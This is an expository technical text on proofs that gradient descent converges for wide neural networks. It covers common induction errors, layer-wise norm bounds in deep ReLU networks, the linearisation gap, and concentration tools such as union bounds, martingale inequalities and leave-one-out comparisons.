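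Gradient descent is also slow under these conditions. The largest step size the table allows is 1.25×10⁻⁶, so each step is guaranteed to reduce the squared error by only about three parts in a hundred million. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 220 million steps.

### Ways such inductions go wrong

The discrete proof bounds quantities in a fixed order. Bounds on the errors up to step k limit how far the weights move by step k + 1. This limits how much the kernel matrix changes and how many neurons switch on or off, which together bound the error at step k + 1. A proof can break this order, or use an induction hypothesis too weak to prove the next step, even when every line looks correct.

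*Assuming the conclusion at step t + 1.* Suppose q_t ≤ 0.1 + q_t² at every step and q_0 = 0. A careless proof uses q_{t+1} ≤ 1/2 to get q_{t+1} ≤ 0.1 + q_{t+1}/2, and so q_{t+1} ≤ 0.2. The bound q_{t+1} ≤ 1/2 is unjustified, because the sequence 0, 5, 5, 5, … satisfies every assumption. If consecutive values also differ by at most 0.3, then q_t ≤ 0.2 implies q_{t+1} ≤ 0.5, and the proof is valid.

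In a network proof, the corresponding error is to bound the weights' movement using the kernel's stability at step t + 1, when that stability is supposed to follow from the movement bound. A related fault is to assume the movement bound without proving it, as in Zhu's first submission. A proof assistant cannot detect this, because "if the weights stay close, the loss decays" is a correct theorem, even though it doesn't establish that the weights stay close.

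An induction proof can use a statement about step t + 1 once it has proved that statement. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves four groups of inequalities together by induction. In one group, no neuron's component along the target direction is more than twice any other's. Another group keeps each of these components between fixed positive limits, and its proof at step t + 1 uses two of the other groups at step t + 1. This is valid because the proofs of those two groups do not use the limits at step t + 1.

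*A constant that worsens at each step.* Let q_0 = 0 and q_{t+1} = q_t + 1, so that q_t = t. A careless induction would conclude that q_t = O(1) for all t, because q_0 = O(1) and q_t + 1 = O(1) whenever q_t = O(1). Each step is true, but the constant hidden in the O grows every time. A correct proof fixes the constant before the induction starts and recovers the same one at step t + 1. In the proof above, the 4 in R′ is the same at every step because the movements form a geometric series. Errors also stay bounded if each step shrinks the earlier ones. If q_{t+1} ≤ 0.9q_t + 1 and q_t starts below 10, it stays below 10. Without such a contraction, errors can accumulate.

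An induction can fail when its hypothesis omits a quantity that the step uses. For example, let q_{t+1} = z_t q_t and z_{t+1} = 2z_t, with q_0 = 1 and z_0 = 1/4. The hypothesis q_t ≤ 1 holds up to step 5, but q_6 = 8, because the hypothesis does not bound z_t.

The induction hypothesis of Du and colleagues bounds only the error, which suffices because the bound holds at every step up to k. If it held only at step k, the error would be small at that step, but the weights could have moved arbitrarily far from initialisation, and the proof could not bound the kernel.

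Training the output signs a_r along with the w_r requires an induction hypothesis that also bounds the movement of a_r, because the velocity of w_r is then proportional to the current a_r. Du and colleagues use a radius of λ0/(16n²) for each a_r and half the earlier R for each w_r, and show that neither bound can be the first to fail. The velocity of a_r depends in turn on the largest inner product |w_r·x_i|, which adds a factor of log(m/δ) to the required width. Zhu also trains both layers, and one of his conditions requires the movement to stay below 1. This keeps every output weight below 2 in absolute value, as the bound on the speed assumes.

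In some problems the weights must travel far, so "small movement" cannot be part of the hypothesis at all. Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Interpolate Using Deep Networks*, study a loss that approaches zero only if the weights grow without limit. With J_t for the loss at step t, ‖V_t‖ for the length of all the weights together and L for the number of hidden layers, their hypothesis has three parts:

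- J_t is at most J_1/(Q(t − 1) + 1), for a fixed Q > 0.
- The ratio log(1/J_t)/‖V_t‖^L is at least as large as at the start.
- The step size times J_t is below a limit that shrinks as ‖V_t‖ grows.

The ratio gives a lower bound on the gradient, and the limit on the step size keeps an update from overshooting. If the induction hypothesis included only the falling loss, the weights could grow so fast that the lower bound on the gradient became useless, and the proof could not show that the loss keeps falling at the claimed rate. Chatterji and colleagues prove the parts in the order given, and the proof of the last part at step t + 1 uses the other two at step t + 1. The theorem needs no minimum width, but the starting loss must be below 1/n^(1+24L).

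Suppose a proof uses a new good event at every step, namely that the kernel matrix is close to its mean, and each event has probability 0.99. The union bound then shows only that all of the first 100 events hold with probability at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. Alternatively, one can divide a total failure probability δ among the steps. For the 220 million steps in the example and δ = 0.1, each step would get 4.5×10⁻¹⁰. This is manageable with an exponential tail bound, which depends on the log of the inverse failure probability, and that rises only from 2.3 to 21.5. With Markov's inequality, R would shrink by a factor of 220 million, and the required width would grow by the square of that factor.

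For full-batch gradient descent, such a proof usually makes the more serious mistake of applying Hoeffding's inequality to the m terms of H(1). This is invalid at any failure probability because the neurons are no longer independent after the first update. Stochastic gradient descent draws new training examples at each step, so a proof can use a new probability bound for each draw, provided that the failure probabilities over all steps add up to at most δ.

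## Deep networks: induction over layers and the choice of norm

With one hidden layer, the random neurons receive the training inputs, which never change. In a deep network, layer ℓ receives the outputs of layer ℓ − 1, which are random at initialisation and change whenever training changes an earlier layer. Proofs for deep networks therefore nest an induction over layers inside the induction over training steps. The main difficulty in the induction over layers is keeping the constants from growing exponentially with depth.

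Zou, Cao and colleagues solved this for ReLU networks in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018). Allen-Zhu, Li and Song did so at about the same time in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018).

### Keeping the signal at length one

The network has L hidden layers of m ReLU neurons each, with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/m. The vector h_ℓ contains the outputs of layer ℓ, and the input h_0 has Euclidean norm 1.

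Hold h_{ℓ−1} fixed. Each neuron in layer ℓ then receives a Gaussian input of variance 2‖h_{ℓ−1}‖²/m, and ReLU sets it to zero half the time. Its squared output averages ‖h_{ℓ−1}‖²/m, so the m neurons together preserve the squared length on average. The relative fluctuation has standard deviation √(5/m), which is 7 per cent at width 1,000. Zou and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to this sum and a union bound over all layers and examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every layer and example satisfies

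|‖h_ℓ‖² − ‖h_{ℓ−1}‖²| ≤ ε‖h_{ℓ−1}‖², with ε = C√(log(nL/δ)/m).

The proof can condition on the previous layer because each layer has its own weights, independent of those below. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so later steps add no new randomness. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that their proof for recurrent networks took 80 pages, compared with 30 for this one.

After L layers the squared length lies between (1 − ε)^L and (1 + ε)^L. For 50 layers and ε = 0.1 this range is 0.005 to 117, which is too wide to be useful. For ε = 1/50 it is 0.36 to 2.7. So ε has to be of order 1/L, which requires a width m of order L² log(nL/δ). The error then grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially, and the length of h_ℓ differs from 1 by at most a constant multiple of ℓ√(log(nL/δ)/m).

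Zou and colleagues state this last bound under the weaker condition m ≥ C² log(nL/δ), which guarantees only ε ≤ 1 and would allow growth like 2^(ℓ/2). Their main theorem assumes a much larger width, so the slip does not affect it.

The layer-by-layer argument also assumes that every error has the same sign. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead work with the ratios ‖h_ℓ‖²/‖h_{ℓ−1}‖². The distribution of each ratio does not depend on h_{ℓ−1}, so the logarithms of the ratios are independent. Their sum has a standard deviation of about √(5L/m), compared with L√(5/m) if all the errors had the same sign. For 50 layers of width 10,000, these are 0.16 and 1.1. To keep the total error below a fixed ε, the width then needs to grow like L instead of L².

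The proofs must also show that different inputs stay distinguishable, since the network cannot fit different labels to inputs that its layers map to the same point. ReLU layers bring inputs closer together. In a very wide network, two inputs at right angles are only about 9 degrees apart after 50 layers, and for any starting angle the separation eventually falls like 9.4/ℓ radians. Zou and colleagues assume that inputs with different labels lie at least φ apart. They show that each layer multiplies this distance by at least 1 − (log 2)/(2L), so at least φ/2 remains at the last layer. The proof requires φ to be at most a small constant divided by L. Given the 9.4/ℓ decay, no argument could preserve a larger separation. For data that are farther apart, one applies the theorem with a smaller φ.

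### Products of many layers

Training also sends error signals backwards through products of the form D_b W_b ⋯ D_a W_a. Here W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ, and D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which neurons are on for the example. The proof needs the spectral norm of the product, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

One factor D_ℓ W_ℓ has spectral norm of about 2.4, so multiplying the norms of 50 layers gives a bound of about 10¹⁹. The product typically barely stretches a vector, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this as follows.

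1. A fixed vector keeps its length up to a constant factor through all the layers, except with probability e^(−cm/L). This is the random-walk argument again.
2. Consider all vectors that are non-zero only on a given set of about m/L coordinates. A finite net covering their directions has e^(c′m/L) points, and c′ is smaller than c if the set is small enough. The union bound over the net then succeeds.
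3. Any vector splits into O(L) blocks of this kind. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths of the blocks add up to at most O(√L) times the length of the vector.

So the spectral norm of the whole product is O(√L).

Zou and colleagues state the weaker bound O(L), but their 2018 proof does not establish it. They place a net over the entire sphere, which takes up to 9^m points. For so many vectors at once, the deviation ε in a single layer is a constant rather than 1/L, and the induction over layers again gives a bound exponential in L. The O(L) bound is still correct, because the argument of Allen-Zhu and colleagues gives a stronger one.

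### How a small weight change spreads

Suppose training changes each weight matrix by a matrix of spectral norm at most ω. As in the two-layer proof, the bounds must hold for all such changes at once, because the trained weights depend on the initial weights.

Suppose the change alters the inputs to the neurons of some layer by a vector of length s, and some neurons switch on or off. At the start, those inputs have standard deviation √(2/m). As in Razborov's argument for a single hidden layer, few neurons start with inputs close to zero, and few of the others receive a change large enough to switch them. Balancing these two counts shows that at most a fraction of about 1.3 s^(2/3) of the neurons can switch, so a change of length 0.001 can switch at most about 1.3 per cent of them.

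A bound on s limits the number of switches, and a bound on the switches in one layer limits s in the next. Alternating between these two facts multiplies the constant at each pass, so after L passes it is exponential in L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this by unrolling the recursion, writing the total change at layer ℓ as a sum over earlier layers a. Each term is the error that first arises at layer a, carried upwards by the product of the layers at initialisation, a product whose norm they have already bounded by O(√L).

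One of the two sources of error is the change in the weights at layer a, which contributes O(ω). This becomes O(√L ω) after the product and O(L^(3/2) ω) after the sum over layers, which is the size that the induction hypothesis allows.

The contribution of switched neurons is harder to bound. A neuron that switches had an input near zero, so its contribution is no larger than the change that switched it, and all of them together contribute O(L^(3/2) ω) at each layer. Carrying that through the product and summing would give L³ω, far more than the hypothesis allows, so the proof also uses sparsity. Only about mω^(2/3)L neurons switch in a layer, so the error vector is sparse. Random layers turn a sparse vector into a short vector plus one with no large entry, and the latter can switch only neurons whose inputs were already very close to zero. The short vectors add up to O(ω^(4/3) L³ log m).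 The lemma assumes that ω is below a small multiple of 1/(L^(9/2) log³ m), which makes this sum smaller than L^(3/2) ω. The hypothesis therefore holds at layer ℓ with the same constant as at layer ℓ − 1.

For the backward signals, Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the relative change by O(ω^(1/3) L² √log m). Because of the cube root, this bound is small only when ω is very small. With 10 layers, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, a bound of 0.1 requires ω = 10⁻⁹. Such a small weight change can still fit the data if the network is wide enough. The output weights in their network are of order one, not 1/√m, so a change of size ω can move the output by about ω√m. When ω = 10⁻⁹, this is of order one at a width m of about 10¹⁸.

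### What depth adds to the width

In these proofs a lower bound on the gradient replaces the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix: as long as the weights stay near their start, the gradient is large whenever the loss is. Zou and colleagues allow each weight matrix to move by τ, of order φ³/(n⁹L¹⁷), and compare two training times. Reaching a small loss takes a time of order n⁵/(mφ). The weights are certain to stay within τ for a time of order τ²φ/(n³L⁴), which is φ⁷/(n²¹L³⁸). Up to logarithms, the first is shorter than the second when

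m ≥ C n²⁶ L³⁸ / φ⁸.

Some losses add a factor that depends on the target accuracy. Of the 38 powers of L, 34 come from τ². Little effort went into reducing these exponents, either in this proof or in the work of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who leave theirs as an unspecified polynomial.

In a third paper from late 2018, Du, Lee and others treated smooth activations. Their bounds were exponential in depth for fully connected networks and polynomial for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. They presented this difference as an advantage of residual networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that fully connected networks also train in polynomial time, so the comparison was only between two upper bounds. A polynomial bound can still be larger than an exponential one at practical depths, since L³⁸ exceeds 2^L at every depth L from 2 to 315.

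### A missing factor of 1/√m

The proofs above show that the loss falls. A stronger claim is that a wide network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. With θ for all the weights together and θ_0 for their starting values, that approximation is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0).

In 2019 Lee and colleagues claimed that, for deep networks with smooth activations, the gap between the outputs of f and f_lin stays of order 1/√m throughout training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, needed this result to show that giving some training examples more weight leaves the final network almost unchanged. They prove that, for a linear model with more parameters than examples, any such scheme that fits the data ends at the same parameters as ordinary training. A small gap to f_lin would extend this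 to wide networks. When they checked Lee and colleagues' proof, they found two errors.

The smaller one concerns the learning rate. Lee and colleagues worked with a rescaled network, which is equivalent to training the first layer of the original network at d/m times the nominal rate, where d is the input dimension and m is the width. For images with 784 pixels and a width of 10,000, the fraction is about 8 per cent, and it goes to zero as the width grows. Zhai and colleagues show that the full rate also works, because the first layer's gradient is no larger than those of the other layers.

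The larger error is in the lemma on which the rate depends. According to this lemma, the gradients at the training inputs differ by at most (M/√m)‖θ − θ′‖ for any θ and θ′ within a fixed distance of the initialisation, where M does not depend on the width. If the weights move a distance of order one in total, this bounds the gap between f and f_lin by a multiple of 1/√m.

To see where the proof fails, let z be the vector of inputs to the neurons of some hidden layer, and let α be the gradient of the output with respect to z. Backpropagation computes α from the corresponding vector α⁺ one layer up. Its k-th entry is

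α_k = σ′(z_k) v_k, where v_k = (1/√m) Σ_j W_jk α⁺_j,

and the W_jk, which start as standard Gaussians, are the weights leading out of neuron k.

Zhai and colleagues change a single bias, the constant added to one neuron's input, so that z_1 moves by an amount s and nothing else in the layer changes. Then σ′(z_1) changes by at most a constant multiple of s, and α_1 changes by that amount times v_1, apart from smaller effects through the layers above. The neuron's outgoing weights form a vector of length about √m, which the factor 1/√m reduces to about 1, and α⁺ has length of order one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives |v_1| = O(1), so the change in α is O(s), whereas the lemma needs O(s/√m).

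### What the objection establishes

Zhai and colleagues are right that a step in the published proof is unsound, since the factor 1/√m asserted there does not follow from bounds on Euclidean lengths. Their argument does not support their further claims that the perturbation is a counterexample and that the bound is impossible to prove, because they only bound v_1 from above, and a counterexample would need a lower bound.

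v_1 is usually small because it is a sum of m terms with nearly random signs, which gives it a typical size of ‖α⁺‖/√m. In the last hidden layer, v_k is exactly W_k/√m, where W_k is the neuron's single output weight. At width 10,000, all 10,000 output weights are below 5.4 in absolute value with probability 0.99, so no |v_k| exceeds 0.054. The vector v has length about 1, so a proof that bounds each |v_k| only by this length loses a factor of almost 20.

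The remedy is to use two norms in the same line. If Δ is the vector of changes in σ′(z), the vector with entries Δ_k v_k has length at most

‖Δ‖ · max_k |v_k|.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) used the Euclidean norm to measure the change and the largest entry to measure the backpropagated signal. A Gaussian tail bound and a union bound over the m neurons show that the largest entry is initially of order √(log m)/√m. Induction from the top layer down then extends the bound to the lower layers and to all weights within a fixed distance of the initial weights. So the rate claimed by Lee and colleagues is correct at least up to logarithmic factors, although their proof is wrong.

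The lemma needs the logarithm. For an activation such as tanh, applying the one-bias change to a neuron whose output weight is among the largest changes the gradient by about s√(log m)/√m, so the lemma with a constant M is false by a factor of about √(log m). The theorem may still hold without the logarithm, because it concerns only the path that training takes, and there is no reason to expect training to change only such a neuron.

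### Starting the last layer at zero

Zhai and colleagues repair the proof by changing the network. They start all the weights of the output layer at zero and leave the other layers Gaussian. In the original set-up the vector of output weights has length about √m. Now it has length at most C_0, the distance that the weights may travel. The backpropagated vectors in all hidden layers are then short, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step that failed before now yields a small factor. The authors bound C_0 by 3m^r for an arbitrary r between 0 and 1/2 and obtain

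|f(x) − f_lin(x)| ≤ C m^(r−1/2)

at all training times. Their main theorem uses r = 1/4, which gives m^(−1/4). At width 10,000 that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for 1/√m.

They say that their method cannot reach 1/√m itself, but this seems too pessimistic. C_0 does not grow with the width, so there is no need to replace it by a power of m. If one keeps it, the backpropagated vectors have length O(C_0/√m), and the same lines of the proof bound the change in the gradients by a multiple of (1 + C_0)/√m.

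Under this repair, the output weights start at zero, so no error signal reaches the hidden layers and their gradients are exactly zero at the start. The linear approximation then contains only the output layer's parameters, which makes it a linear model on fixed random features. The hidden layers begin to move only after the output weights have moved, and in a wide network this movement has little effect on the output. The repaired theorem is correct, but it describes a network that learns almost entirely through its last layer. Zhu's paired neurons also give an initial output of zero, but they keep the hidden layer's gradients nonzero. With this pairing, every output weight starts at size one, so the largest v_k is 1/√m, with no logarithmic factor.

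### The same rate in the sup norm

Zhu met a related problem while formalising the two-layer theory in Lean, which requires an explicit choice of norm for measuring the distance between weight settings. The linearisation error is at most half the size of the second derivative of f times the square of the distance moved, and both the size of the derivative and the distance depend on the norm.

In the sup norm, the distance is the largest change in any one neuron. Because Zhu trains both layers, the second derivative contains the term

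(2/√m) Σ_j δa_j σ′(w_j·x) (δw_j·x),

where δa_j and δw_j are the changes in the output weight and the hidden weights of neuron j. Setting every δa_j to 1 and every δw_j to x/‖x‖ is a change of size one in the sup norm. At w_j = 0, where the slope of tanh is 1, the m terms add up to 2√m‖x‖, so the second derivative is of order √m. In the Euclidean norm the same change has length √(2m), and for changes of length one the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the second derivative by a multiple of 1/√m. The sup-norm calculation is on paper, while Lean has checked the Euclidean bound.

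An earlier sup-norm theorem in Zhu's code assumed a second derivative of order 1/√m. That assumption cannot hold with a constant independent of the width near points where σ′ is non-zero, so the theorem was valid but useless. Zhu concludes only that the calculation rules out one route to the 1/√m rate, not that linearisation fails during training.

Even the sup-norm argument works with a better bound on the movement. Zhu combines the second derivative of order √m with a movement of order one, but his own convergence theorem bounds every neuron's movement by a multiple of 1/√m, which is a sup-norm bound.

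| Norm and movement bound | Second derivative | Movement | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup norm, movement of order one | √m | 1 | √m |
| Sup norm, movement from Zhu's theorem | √m | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Euclidean norm | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m |

At width 10,000 and ignoring constants, the first row gives an error of 100 and the other two give 0.01. No Lean proof yet combines the Euclidean linearisation bound with the convergence theorem. The bound assumes that the error decays exponentially, but Zhu proved that decay for weights measured in the sup norm.

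## When the trained weights depend on the data

The Gaussian bound on ⟨w, ξ⟩ requires the initial weight vector w to be independent of the noise vector ξ. After the first step of gradient descent, the weights depend on ξ, so this argument no longer justifies the bound. Continuing to use the bound after that step is probably the most common mistake in these proofs.

Suppose d = 10,000, the noise vector ξ has standard Gaussian coordinates, and w has a starting scale of σ0 = 0.01. The length of w and the standard deviation of ⟨w, ξ⟩ are then both about 1. One update adds 0.01ξ to w. This added vector also has length about 1, but it increases ⟨w, ξ⟩ by 0.01‖ξ‖² ≈ 100.

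| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Length of w | 1 | 1.4 |
| Typical size of ⟨w, ξ⟩, for the vector used in the update | 1 | 100 |
| Typical size of ⟨w, ξ′⟩, for a new noise vector | 1 | 1.4 |
| Bound at δ = 0.01 if w and the noise vector were independent | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The bound of 3.6 is correct for the new vector ξ′ but about 28 times too small for ξ. After 100 such updates with the same ξ, the inner product would be about 10,000. If each of the 100 updates used a new noise vector, w would have length about 10, and its inner product with the next vector would typically be about 10 in absolute value.

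In this example the argument is easy to repair, because for fixed ξ the updated weight vector is still Gaussian, with mean 0.01ξ instead of zero. In a network the coefficient of ξ depends on w, so the updated vector is not Gaussian and proofs use other methods. Some prove the bound for every weight vector that training could reach, some analyse training that draws new examples at every step, and some compare the run with another that never used ξ. The signal-noise decomposition expands the trained weights in terms of the fixed random vectors.

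### Bounds for every weight vector at once

As with the "there exists" event for neurons near their threshold, a proof can cover every w within a distance R of w(0) at once, using the bound |⟨w, ξ⟩| ≤ |⟨w(0), ξ⟩| + R‖ξ‖. In the example, R = 1 and the bound is about 101. The true value is the same because the update points along ξ, so the bound can't be improved without information about the direction of movement.

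More can be gained for averages over many examples. Suppose a proof needs the average over n examples of some quantity between 0 and 1, which depends on the direction of w, to be within 0.1 of its mean. For one direction fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.01 requires n = 265. For a trained w, the proof must cover all directions, again with a finite net. Razborov uses the standard fact that, in d dimensions, some net of at most (1 + 2/ε)^d unit vectors comes within ε of every unit vector. For ε = 1/4, this bound is 9^d. A union bound over the net replaces log(2/δ) ≈ 5.3 with about 2.2d, so in 10,000 dimensions the required n rises to 1.1 million.

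The proof must then extend the bound from the net to all unit vectors. Razborov does this for the smallest singular value of a matrix M. If ‖Mv‖ ≥ s for every v in a net with ε = s/(2‖M‖), then moving from any unit vector to the nearest net vector changes ‖Mv‖ by at most s/2, so ‖Mv‖ ≥ s/2 for every unit vector v.

For ReLU this step fails whenever the quantity involves a neuron's on-off state, which can change under an arbitrarily small movement of the weights. One can count activation patterns instead of directions. A hyperplane through the origin can split 100 points in three dimensions in at most 9,902 of the 2^100 conceivable ways. For n points in d dimensions, with n much larger than d, the logarithm of the maximum count is of order d log(n/d), so this again introduces a factor of about d.

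The set of neurons that training disturbs depends on the data. Razborov therefore proves a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) that holds for every sufficiently large subset of neurons at once, a step he found "surprisingly difficult". The union bound loses little when the excluded subset is small, because the loss depends on the logarithm of the number of possible subsets. For example, there are about 2.6×10²³ ways to remove 10 neurons from 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 54.

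### A tighter bound at the starting point

A uniform bound may be too weak at only one point of the trajectory. If that point is the start, the proof can use the independence of the weights from the data, which holds only there. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) takes this approach. The labels come from k + 1 ReLU neurons with orthonormal weight vectors. Pre-training has found k of these vectors, and the remaining neuron of the trained network starts very small, in a random direction. The output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, and in the limit only the direction w of the new neuron moves. Gradient flow uses the same n Gaussian inputs throughout, so w depends on them as soon as training starts.

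The new neuron's motion depends on two averages over the training set. Both use the remainder of a neuron's response after subtracting the part that the k pre-trained neurons can reproduce. H_n(w) is the average product of the new neuron's remainder and the missing neuron's remainder, and D_n(w) is the average square of the new neuron's remainder. The best output weight for the new neuron is H_n/D_n, and the loss is then a constant minus H_n²/D_n. If H_n is positive, the new neuron turns towards the missing direction.

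At a random starting direction, the expected value of H_n is only of order 1/k. With n of order d, the bound uniform over the sphere has constant error, which is too large to determine the sign of H_n. Reducing the error to order 1/k would take about k²d examples, up to logarithmic factors. But the starting direction is independent of the training inputs, so we can hold it fixed and apply Bernstein's inequality, which needs only n ≥ Ck² log(1/δ).

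Getting n down to order k² takes some care, because H_n contains the inverse of a k-by-k matrix estimated from the data. Bounding the error of that matrix in norm to accuracy 1/k would require n of order k³. Boursier and Flammarion expand H_n so that matrix and vector errors appear only multiplied in pairs, so accuracy 1/√k is enough for each. The errors that appear singly are scalars defined by fixed vectors, and Bernstein's inequality bounds them directly.

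The proof needs an estimate of H_n at this precision only at the start. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so H_n²/D_n never decreases. The uniform bound keeps D_n between two positive constants, so |H_n| stays at least of order 1/k. Since H_n changes continuously, it cannot become negative.

A constant error is again too large near the target, where the force that turns the neuron also goes to zero. There the proof switches to a local bound whose error shrinks with the distance to the target. With these three kinds of estimate, n ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) examples suffice when k exceeds a constant and d ≥ Ck² log(1/δ). The condition on d makes the neuron likely to start where it can reach the right direction. In the experiments, k was 20, d was 500 and n was 4,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a uniform bound accurate enough for the start of training would have needed 200,000 examples.

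The argument requires the leftover neuron to be independent of the fine-tuning data. If some fine-tuning examples had appeared in pre-training, the bound at the start would need another justification.

### Fresh samples at every step

The independence problem disappears if every step uses examples not used in any earlier step. The weights at step t then depend only on the initial weights and the earlier batches. Conditional on those, the weights are fixed and the new batch is independent of them. Sample splitting achieves the same effect with a fixed dataset by dividing the data into T parts and using each part for one step.

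When training is long, splitting the data into a separate batch for each step leaves few examples per step. Suppose a million examples are split evenly among 100 steps, and each step averages quantities between 0 and 1. With a total failure probability of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at each step by 0.022. For a single average over all million examples, the bound is 0.0016 at the same failure probability. The earlier gradient-descent example takes 220 million steps, so it would need 220 million separate batches.

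LaBonte and Muthukumar draw a fresh minibatch at every step. Their inputs have coordinates of ±1, the label is −x_1x_2, and the third coordinate is a misleading feature that agrees with the label on all but a small fraction of examples. They define a separate event for each source of randomness:

- Each neuron's starting weight vector has about the right length outside the three special coordinates and no unusually large coordinate, and about half of the output signs are positive.
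- For each minibatch, every neuron's gradient is close to its average over the whole data distribution.
- At each step of the later training phase, the positive and the negative neurons contribute almost equally to the network's margins, which measure how strongly it favours a label.
- For a test point, no neuron has a large inner product with the uninformative coordinates.

The test event is easy to bound because the test point is independent of the whole training run. For the minibatches, let B be the batch size and a the neuron's output weight. Each coordinate of the gradient is an average of B independent terms between −2|a| and 2|a|, so by Hoeffding's inequality its error is at most |a|√(8 log(2/δ)/B) with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ about e^(−log² d), a union bound over the coordinates, the neurons and the T steps gives a failure probability smaller than any fixed power of 1/d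 when d is large. The published lemma drops the factor 8 between one line and the next, but restoring it only multiplies the required batch size by a constant.

The batch size has to exceed d log⁶(d)/θ² by a growing factor, where θ is the length of the starting weight vectors. The d appears because the errors in all d coordinates together form a vector that must stay much shorter than θ. The simulation used d = 100, θ = 0.01 and batches of 5,000 examples, while the formula gives 9.5 billion for those values if its constant is 1.

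The margin event has a weaker justification. Its proof treats the trained weights on the misleading feature as having fixed magnitudes and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the neurons' output signs as if the signs were still independent. But the signs determine the network's output during training, and the output sets every neuron's growth rate, so the trained magnitudes depend on the signs. The other events imply only that the counts of positive and negative neurons are nearly equal and that the magnitudes agree up to a constant factor, which is not enough to show that the two groups' contributions are nearly equal.

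A repair looks possible. The paper argues that the neurons grow by nearly the same factor during the later phase. If one divides out this common factor and shows that the remainder depends, up to a small error, only on each neuron's own starting values, Hoeffding's inequality applies to those values. The repaired proof would have to show that the error is small enough, which the published proof does not do.

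### Drift and accumulated noise

LaBonte and Muthukumar bound the error at each step and add up the bounds, as if all the errors pointed the same way. Their bound on the total error over T steps therefore grows like T, although errors from fresh samples mostly cancel. Martingale inequalities account for this cancellation.

Let D_t be the noise in step t, meaning the difference between the actual update and its average given everything that happened before. Given the past, D_t has mean zero, and the running sum of such terms is called a martingale. If |D_t| ≤ c at every step, Azuma's inequality states that

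P(|D_1 + … + D_T| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−s²/(2Tc²)).

The proof follows that of Hoeffding's inequality, but conditions on the past at each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total noise after T steps is therefore at most c√(2T log(2/δ)), while a steady drift grows like T. Suppose the drift is 0.1 per step and the noise is at most 1 per step in absolute value, so c = 1. With δ = 0.01, the total drift after 100 steps is 10 and the noise bound is 33. After 10,000 steps, the drift is 1,000 and the bound is 326. The drift overtakes the noise bound after about 1,060 steps.

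Freedman's inequality also uses the variance. If the conditional variances of the D_t add up to at most v, the sum exceeds s at some time up to T with probability at most exp(−s²/(2v + 2cs/3)). With a standard deviation of 0.1 per step in the same example, the bound on the noise after 10,000 steps drops from 326 to 34. The inequality covers all times up to T at once, so it can be used directly in an induction.

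A bound of the form |D_t| ≤ c usually holds only while the weights stay in the range that the induction is meant to establish. Proofs usually handle this with a first-exit argument adapted to random sums, setting D_t to zero from the first step at which the weights have left the range. Whether that has happened depends only on the past, so the modified sum is still a martingale with bounded terms. If the modified sum stays small enough that the weights cannot leave the range, D_t was never set to zero, and the bound holds for the real run. Conditioning on the weights staying in the range until step T would not work, because that event depends on later samples, and given it D_t no longer has mean zero.

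In 2021, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath separated drift from martingale noise in this way to study how many fresh examples gradient descent needs to find a single hidden direction (*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*).

If the errors added up, replacing T by √T in LaBonte and Muthukumar's bounds would allow batches T times smaller. But the weights in their analysis grow geometrically, so the proof would have to track how early errors grow.

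### Training without one example

Leave-one-out arguments keep the full dataset and introduce a second run, identical except that it omits example i. Its weights w^(−i) do not depend on ξ_i, so the Gaussian bound applies to them. For the real weights,

⟨w, ξ_i⟩ = ⟨w^(−i), ξ_i⟩ + ⟨w − w^(−i), ξ_i⟩,

and the last term is at most ‖w − w^(−i)‖ ‖ξ_i‖. The work lies in showing that the two runs stay close.

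If the loss is an average over n examples and the total training time is about 1, omitting one example changes the weights directly by about ξ_i/n. The last term is then of order d/n. With d = 10,000, it is 0.01 when n is a million and 100 when n is a hundred. Leave-one-out therefore suits problems in which no single example matters much. When n is far below d and the network memorises the noise in its training examples, the weights from the real run and the comparison run differ too much along ξ_i for the proof to work.

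The direct change can also grow during training, because a small gap between the runs gives them different gradients. The gap can widen by a factor of up to e^(Lt), where L bounds the second derivative of the loss and t is the training time. For Lt = 10 this factor is about 22,000. Proofs need some structure to avoid this growth.

*Strong convexity* removes the feedback altogether. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) studies a fitted memory that stores n pairs of vectors, with n of order d². Its proof omits one pair, solves the problem without it, and takes one Newton step towards the full problem. The omitted pair is independent of the starting solution, so the proof can control the result of the step. The gradient there is small, and strong convexity then implies that the distance to the true solution is also small, of order 1/d. This result is about the minimiser,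 not a training path.

A first-exit argument can track the training path itself. In a two-class model, *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) compares gradient flow on a balanced sample of n examples with the flow after one example is deleted. Deletion changes the class weights from 1/2 each to (1 ± 1/(n − 1))/2, which is 50.05 and 49.95 per cent for n = 1,000. The perturbed path satisfies a decay estimate as long as it stays in a tube around the balanced path.

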